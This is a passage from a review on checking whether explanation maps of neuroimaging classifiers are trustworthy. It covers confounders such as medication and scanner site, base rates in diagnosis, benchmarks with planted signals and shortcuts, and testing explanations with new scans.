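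**Medication.** In the depression study by Chen and colleagues, 87 of the 100 patients were taking antidepressants. If none of the 77 controls were, a classifier that detected only the drugs would classify 164 of the 177 people correctly, or 93%. The study's classifier averaged 76.7% accuracy. Chen and colleagues adjusted their group comparison for sex and head movement, both of which differed between the groups, but don't list medication among the adjustments.

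Medication can also confound the studies behind a reference map. *Identification of a Diagnosis-Selective Neurobiological Substrate for Bipolar Disorder, Major Depressive Disorder* kept studies of medicated patients because those studies make up so much of the literature. Müller and colleagues' analyses of unmedicated patients offer little reassurance, because their full set of studies showed no convergence for medication to explain.

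**Scanner site.** If one hospital contributes mostly patients and another mostly controls, a network can learn to recognise the scanner. The tests of *Rhamba* on ADHD data show how much the site can matter. Accuracy was about 66% when the same sites supplied both training and test participants. When the developers tested the models on sites not used in training, accuracy averaged 93.1% on the training data and 47.5% at the new sites, where they put chance at 50%. Two established models, SwiFT and NeuroSTORM, also did no better than about chance at new sites. The maps that *Rhamba* relates to the ADHD literature appear to come from the test in which training and test participants shared sites, so they may describe rules that don't hold at other hospitals.

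In the ABIDE data, knowing only the site barely helps to predict the diagnosis. The proportion of people with autism ranges from 12 of 39 at one site in Baltimore to 38 of 61 in Utah, but guessing the more common label at each site would be right only 56% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "control". Recognising the scanner can't by itself explain an accuracy of 98.2%, though a network could still learn a different rule for each scanner. Vidya and colleagues mixed the sites across training and test data, so their accuracy doesn't show how well the model would do at a new site.

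Many papers on autism and ADHD analyse the same public datasets that developers use to train models. A resting-state meta-analysis that includes those papers is partly based on the model's own training scans. Researchers should remove such papers from the meta-analysis before the comparison, much as they keep test participants out of the training data.

### From a group map to one patient

Even if a model passes all these checks and its average map matches a good reference, a doctor still has to decide whether a particular person has the condition. Vidya and colleagues report that their model identifies 98% of people with autism and 98% of people without it, and put the prevalence of autism at around 3%. If these rates held in a population of 10,000, the model would flag 294 of the 300 autistic people and 194 of the other 9,700. About 40% of the people it flagged would not have autism. The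 group map is the same for all 488 of them, so it can't help the doctor tell which results are wrong.

In a specialist clinic, autism is more common, so a larger share of the positive results would be right. But the patients there who don't have autism have other problems, while the study's controls were developing typically. For a depressed patient, the hard question may be whether the illness is bipolar disorder. A model trained only to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones has not learned to answer it. *Insula activity in resting-state differentiates bipolar from unipolar depression* found only ten eligible resting-state studies that directly compared the two kinds of depression, with 234 patients in one group and 296 in the other.

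Comparing the patient's own map with the literature doesn't solve the problem either. The study of a shared depression circuit found that patients differ markedly in where they have lost grey matter, and *Large Individual Differences in Functional Connectivity in the Context of Major Depression* (van der Wijk, Zamyadi and colleagues, 2024) reports large differences in connectivity too. If a patient's map looks unlike the reference, the model may be wrong, or the patient may differ from the average. Vidya and colleagues call for maps of individual scans as a next step.

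One alternative is to compare patients with themselves over time. *Frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression* follows people over many scans, partly because decades of group studies had found only modest differences. Repeated scans could show whether a diagnostic model's explanation map for a patient stays the same from one week to the next, and whether it changes when the depression lifts. A map that changed as much between two scans in the same week as it did when the depression lifted would be a poor basis for treatment decisions, even if the group average matched the literature well.

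## Tests in which the right answer is known

If a model's explanation map disagrees with the literature, the model, the saliency method or the literature may be wrong. Researchers can tell which if they know in advance where the information is, and the surest way to know is to add it to the data themselves. Suppose they plant a pattern in the left hippocampus and make a label depend only on that pattern. A network that predicts the label must be using the pattern, so a map that misses the hippocampus is wrong, even if the other regions it highlights look familiar.

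Expert opinion can't replace this kind of ground truth, for two reasons given by Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*. Experts may overlook a real feature that the network has found and mark down a correct map for including it. They may also expect a map to include a region because of small studies or a confounder, and mark down a correct map for leaving it out. Both problems apply to Neurosynth, which pools what experts have reported.

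### Simulated brains and real task scans

*Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks* (McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues, 2023) began with noisy 32 × 32 pixel images as simple stand-ins for brain scans. Each image belonged to class A, B or C. Every class had six active squares: one unique to that class, two that were each shared with one other class, and three shared by all classes.

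Their ground truth for a class is its pattern minus the average of the three patterns. For class A, this gives:

| Squares active in | Activity in A | Ground truth for A |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.67 |
| A and one other class | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three classes | 1 | 0 |
| B only, or C only | 0 | −0.33 |
| B and C | 0 | −0.67 |

A square that is active in every class doesn't help to identify A, so its ground-truth value is zero. A map of where A is active, which is roughly what a uniformity map or an ordinary ALE map provides, would correlate with this ground truth at only 0.48. A perfect saliency map can therefore correlate poorly with a perfect activation map.

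The score for a saliency map is its correlation with the ground truth. A second score measures how well the map for class B, computed on an image of class A, shows the changes that would turn A into B. The ground truth for this score is B's pattern minus A's.

Every model classified all the test images correctly, but the quality of their maps varied widely. The best maps by the first score came from a simple classifier that compares each image with the average image of each class. When McClure and colleagues shifted the squares by up to a pixel for each simulated person, that classifier did worse, and networks trained with adversarial noise did best.

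Adversarial noise is the small change to an input that does most to lower the probability of the right answer:

minimise p(y | x + δ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the scan, y is its correct label, δ is the noise and ε limits its size. During training, the software repeatedly finds such noise and adjusts the network so that it still outputs y. This prevents the network from depending on tiny fluctuations in a few voxels, which would make its gradients erratic.

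McClure and colleagues repeated the comparison on activation maps from 965 people in the Human Connectome Project and kept 95 people for testing. The models had to recognise which of seven tasks a map came from. The noise limit was equivalent to a tenth of a standard deviation per voxel.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparison with class averages | 91.3% |
| Linear convolutional network | 95.7% |
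| Linear convolutional network, adversarial noise | 99.2% |
| Multinomial regression | 97.4% |
| Convolutional network | 98.4% |
| Convolutional network, random noise | 98.9% |
| Convolutional network, adversarial noise | 98.1% |

The convolutional network trained with adversarial noise produced significantly better maps than the other models on both scores, although it was no more accurate than the ordinary network. The classifier based on comparison with class averages had the best maps in the first simulation but the worst in this one on the first score. In the 2020 preprint of the same title, which didn't include that classifier, multiplying the gradient by the input produced the worst maps.

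The ground truth for the real scans is only approximate. For each person, it is the activation map for one task minus the average of that person's maps for all seven. It shows where the tasks differ but not which differences the network used. If several regions carry the same information and the network uses only some of them, an accurate map can get a lower score. Adversarial training also changes the network, perhaps by making it use more of the informative voxels. The higher scores after adversarial training are a good reason to use it when the aim is to study the brain, but they don't show that gradients are accurate for networks trained the ordinary way.

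McClure and colleagues also object to checking maps against Neurosynth, as the DeepLight study did. This check assumes that the reference map contains all the relevant information, and it can't show where extra activity would be evidence against the right answer.

### Planted shapes, lesions and artificial diseases

Stefan Haufe, who led the work on suppressor variables, and his colleagues have built a series of benchmarks with planted signals. The simplest appear in *XAI-TRIS* (2023) and *EXACT* (2024). In one task, a network must distinguish a T-shaped figure near the top left of an image from an L-shaped one near the bottom right. Smoothing the background noise makes pixels outside the figure correlate with pixels inside it, so the outside pixels become suppressors. Popular saliency methods scored lower because they highlighted these pixels as well.

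Oliveira and colleagues applied the test to brain images. They took slices from structural scans of 1,007 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each, either all round or all irregular. The network's task was to classify the lesions as round or irregular. If the lesions in a slice cover n pixels, the score is the share of the map's n highest-valued pixels that lie inside them.

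Nearly all the networks were more than 90% accurate. Even on slices that every network classified correctly, individual maps ranged from very good to very poor. A doctor therefore can't assume that one patient's map is as good as the method's average. The score can mark down accurate maps, though, because a network could recognise the type from a single lesion, and an accurate map would then leave out the others.

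In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) constructed labels for unaltered structural scans of about 45,000 people. One label was the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. A network could normally estimate this volume from the size of the rest of the brain, so they removed the variation that the caudate shares with other structures. The network could no longer predict the corrected value when they blanked out the caudate region, which confirms that only that region contained the information.

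They also created "artificial diseases", in which a person counts as ill if one corrected measure is high and another, from a different region, is low. The networks were at least 80% accurate. This is less impressive than it sounds, because calling everyone "healthy" would have been about 75% accurate, but it shows that the networks had learned something.

GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, two of the most common methods in neuroimaging, failed. GradCAM often missed the target region, and relevance propagation, with the rules that developers usually apply to photographs, highlighted regions that had no information about the label. SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. InputXGradient, the most basic form of relevance propagation, also did well, so the problem seems to lie in the rules added later. DeepLight's maps also came from relevance propagation, but nobody has run this test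 on fMRI, so it is unclear whether they have the same fault.

Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad mainly because it needs no reference input, which is hard to choose for brain scans. Their advice conflicts with that of Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, who found SmoothGrad less faithful than reference-based methods on fMRI data. The two studies used different scans and different tests. Thomas and colleagues used an occlusion test, which favours methods that take the size of each voxel's reading into account, while Siegel and colleagues scored maps against a known location. DeepLift and InputXGradient did well in both studies' tests, but neither did well in the randomisation checks on fMRI data.

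In a separate stage, Siegel and colleagues trained a network to predict age and compared its maps with 17 anatomical signs of ageing from a published analysis. SmoothGrad did well here too, but they call this stage a plausibility check, not ground truth.

### From planted signals to patients

Existing evidence suggests that a method's results on one kind of data don't carry over easily to another. The class-average classifier produced some of the best maps in McClure and colleagues' first simulation and some of the worst on real scans. Siegel and colleagues found that relevance propagation and GradCAM did well on photographs and SmoothGrad was weaker, roughly the reverse of how the methods did on brain scans. A method that passes a test on structural scans could likewise fail one on fMRI.

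Planted signals are also usually much easier to detect than a psychiatric disorder. Oliveira and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to have better maps. Most of their networks were over 90% accurate, but SLIM-Brain was 63.5% accurate on ADHD, so its maps may well be worse than the benchmark scores suggest.

A closer test would simulate patients by adding a weak pattern to resting scans of healthy volunteers. The pattern would appear in different regions in each simulated patient, and researchers would weaken it until the networks' accuracy fell to about 65%. A saliency method that still found the regions would deserve more trust. But this couldn't prove that the method works for depression, because nobody knows whether depression resembles the added pattern.

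### A planted shortcut

The tests so far check whether a map highlights the right evidence. To validate a diagnostic model, a researcher also needs to know whether the map would look different if the model used the wrong evidence. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, which a model could use as a shortcut. In a second version, half of each group had the watermark, and in a third, none did.

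The table gives the probability that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph:

| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut, since they did much worse when it stopped working. Their saliency maps did not distinguish them from the other networks, because the maps of all the networks gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The area's importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

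Across five saliency methods, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or harmless in training explained only 2% to 3%. This is partly because the watermark's presence left less variation to explain, but it is still at most about a tenth of the remainder.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. When they recoded the photographs so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermark less importance instead of more, although the pictures were the same. If this holds for fMRI, the fusiform gyrus could stand out on a face network's map because it responds strongly to faces, even if the network does not use that region.

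The study was limited to photographs and one type of network, and it didn't test plain gradients or SmoothGrad. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores, and signed maps might have separated the networks better.

#### A version with Neurosynth

No one appears to have published this control with a Neurosynth map as the reference. The following design is a proposal:

1. Train 20 networks in the usual way on scans of people looking at faces, bodies, places and tools.
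2. Shuffle the labels of the same scans, then add one of four faint patterns to each scan to match its new label. The patterns could imitate the effect of head movement at the edge of the brain. Train 20 more networks on these scans.
3. Check that the second set of networks falls to chance when the patterns are missing.
4. Compute maps for both sets on the same new face scans, with and without the added pattern, and correlate them with Neurosynth's "face" map.
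5. Count how many networks in each set pass a threshold chosen beforehand.

The two counts give the match rates for the likelihood ratio described earlier. If 18 of the 20 ordinary networks and 15 of the 20 shortcut networks match, the ratio is 1.2, and a match does almost nothing to distinguish the two kinds of network. If only 2 of the shortcut networks match, the ratio is 9.

A harder version of this test would plant the patterns inside the fusiform gyrus. An accurate map of a network that relied on them as a shortcut would highlight a known face region, so comparing the map with Neurosynth would probably not reveal the problem.

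For a diagnosis such as ADHD, researchers can build only the shortcut networks, because no network is known to recognise the disorder for the right reasons. The shortcut networks are still a useful control, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by their match rate. If 60% of them match the "ADHD" map, the ratio is at most 1.7, even if every sound model matches it.

### New scans as the test

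Another option is to use an explanation to predict the result of a new experiment. *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (Antonello, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this for language. Three people listened to 20 hours of stories in the scanner, and a model learned to predict each voxel's response from the text. For a chosen voxel, the researchers found the short phrases with the highest predicted responses, and a language model summarised them in a short explanation, such as "food preparation". The language model then wrote new stories with one paragraph for each explanation, and the same people read them in the scanner.

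If the explanation is right, the voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others. This happened for 41 of 51 voxels, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations, and Antonello and colleagues estimated that the largest achievable increase was 0.4 to 0.7 for most voxels. Even the stories that failed to produce the predicted response matched their explanations well, so the researchers attribute the failures mainly to the models. Voxels were more likely to respond as predicted when models built on two different language models agreed about them.

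The method can also support an explanation that the literature would not suggest. Three brain areas respond to places, and stories written for one of them tended to activate all three. Antonello and colleagues therefore looked for text that would activate one area and not the others. For the parahippocampal place area, they found "unappetizing foods", and new scans of one participant confirmed it. This explanation would have counted as a mistake in a comparison with Neurosynth's "place" map. The attempt failed for the occipital place area, another of the three.

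A successful test shows that a kind of content drives a voxel, but other content may drive it as well. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

Singh and colleagues compared the same maps from their question-answering model with Neurosynth and with responses to new stories. Average agreement was similarly weak in both comparisons, although they covered different people and voxels. For the new stories, 33 of the 35 correlations were positive. A useful next step would be to check whether the questions whose maps agree best with Neurosynth also do best on the new stories. If they don't, agreement with Neurosynth is a poor guide to which maps to believe.

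These experiments test models that predict brain activity from text, but researchers could adapt the idea to networks such as DeepLight, which take brain activity as input. DeepLight's "face" map included the temporal pole, which Thomas and colleagues linked to thinking about other people's minds. If DeepLight uses that region, it should be more likely to output "face" when people follow stories about what others think and want, even with no face on the screen. Networks that diagnose conditions such as ADHD are harder to test this way, because a story can't temporarily induce the condition.

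### Literature as one check among several

Kohoutová, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a unified framework for interpreting machine-learning models in neuroimaging*, proposed a protocol that includes biological plausibility among its checks. Dartmouth's *A systematic approach to building machine learning models for neuroimaging* describes the protocol's three levels. At the model level, researchers measure sensitivity, specificity and how well the model generalises. At the feature level, they identify which features matter to the model's predictions. At the biology level, they look for support in earlier literature and other studies.

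The order of the levels matters. SLIM-Brain's accuracy on ADHD was close to that of always answering "control", so there was little to explain at the later levels. Planted signals and shortcuts belong at the feature level because they test whether the method for identifying features can be trusted. A map that hasn't passed such a test isn't ready to be compared with Neurosynth. At the biology level, a new experiment is stronger evidence than a literature search because the researcher can't choose a favourable result after seeing the map.

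In practice, the last level can become a formality. *Identifying and Predicting Autism Spectrum Disorder Based on Multi-Site Structural MRI* follows the framework, but at the final stage it describes earlier literature as having "proved" the model's plausibility. Kohoutová and colleagues were more cautious, calling the analyses "a limited set of tests" in their abstract and describing interpretation as an open-ended process involving several studies and laboratories. *Data-driven vestibular fMRI in PPPD and residual dizziness after BPPV*, a 2026 review of research on dizziness, similarly recommends combining plausibility with sensitivity analyses and independent replication. For a diagnostic model, replication should include patients from hospitals that contributed no training data, because simulations cannot show how the model will behave there.
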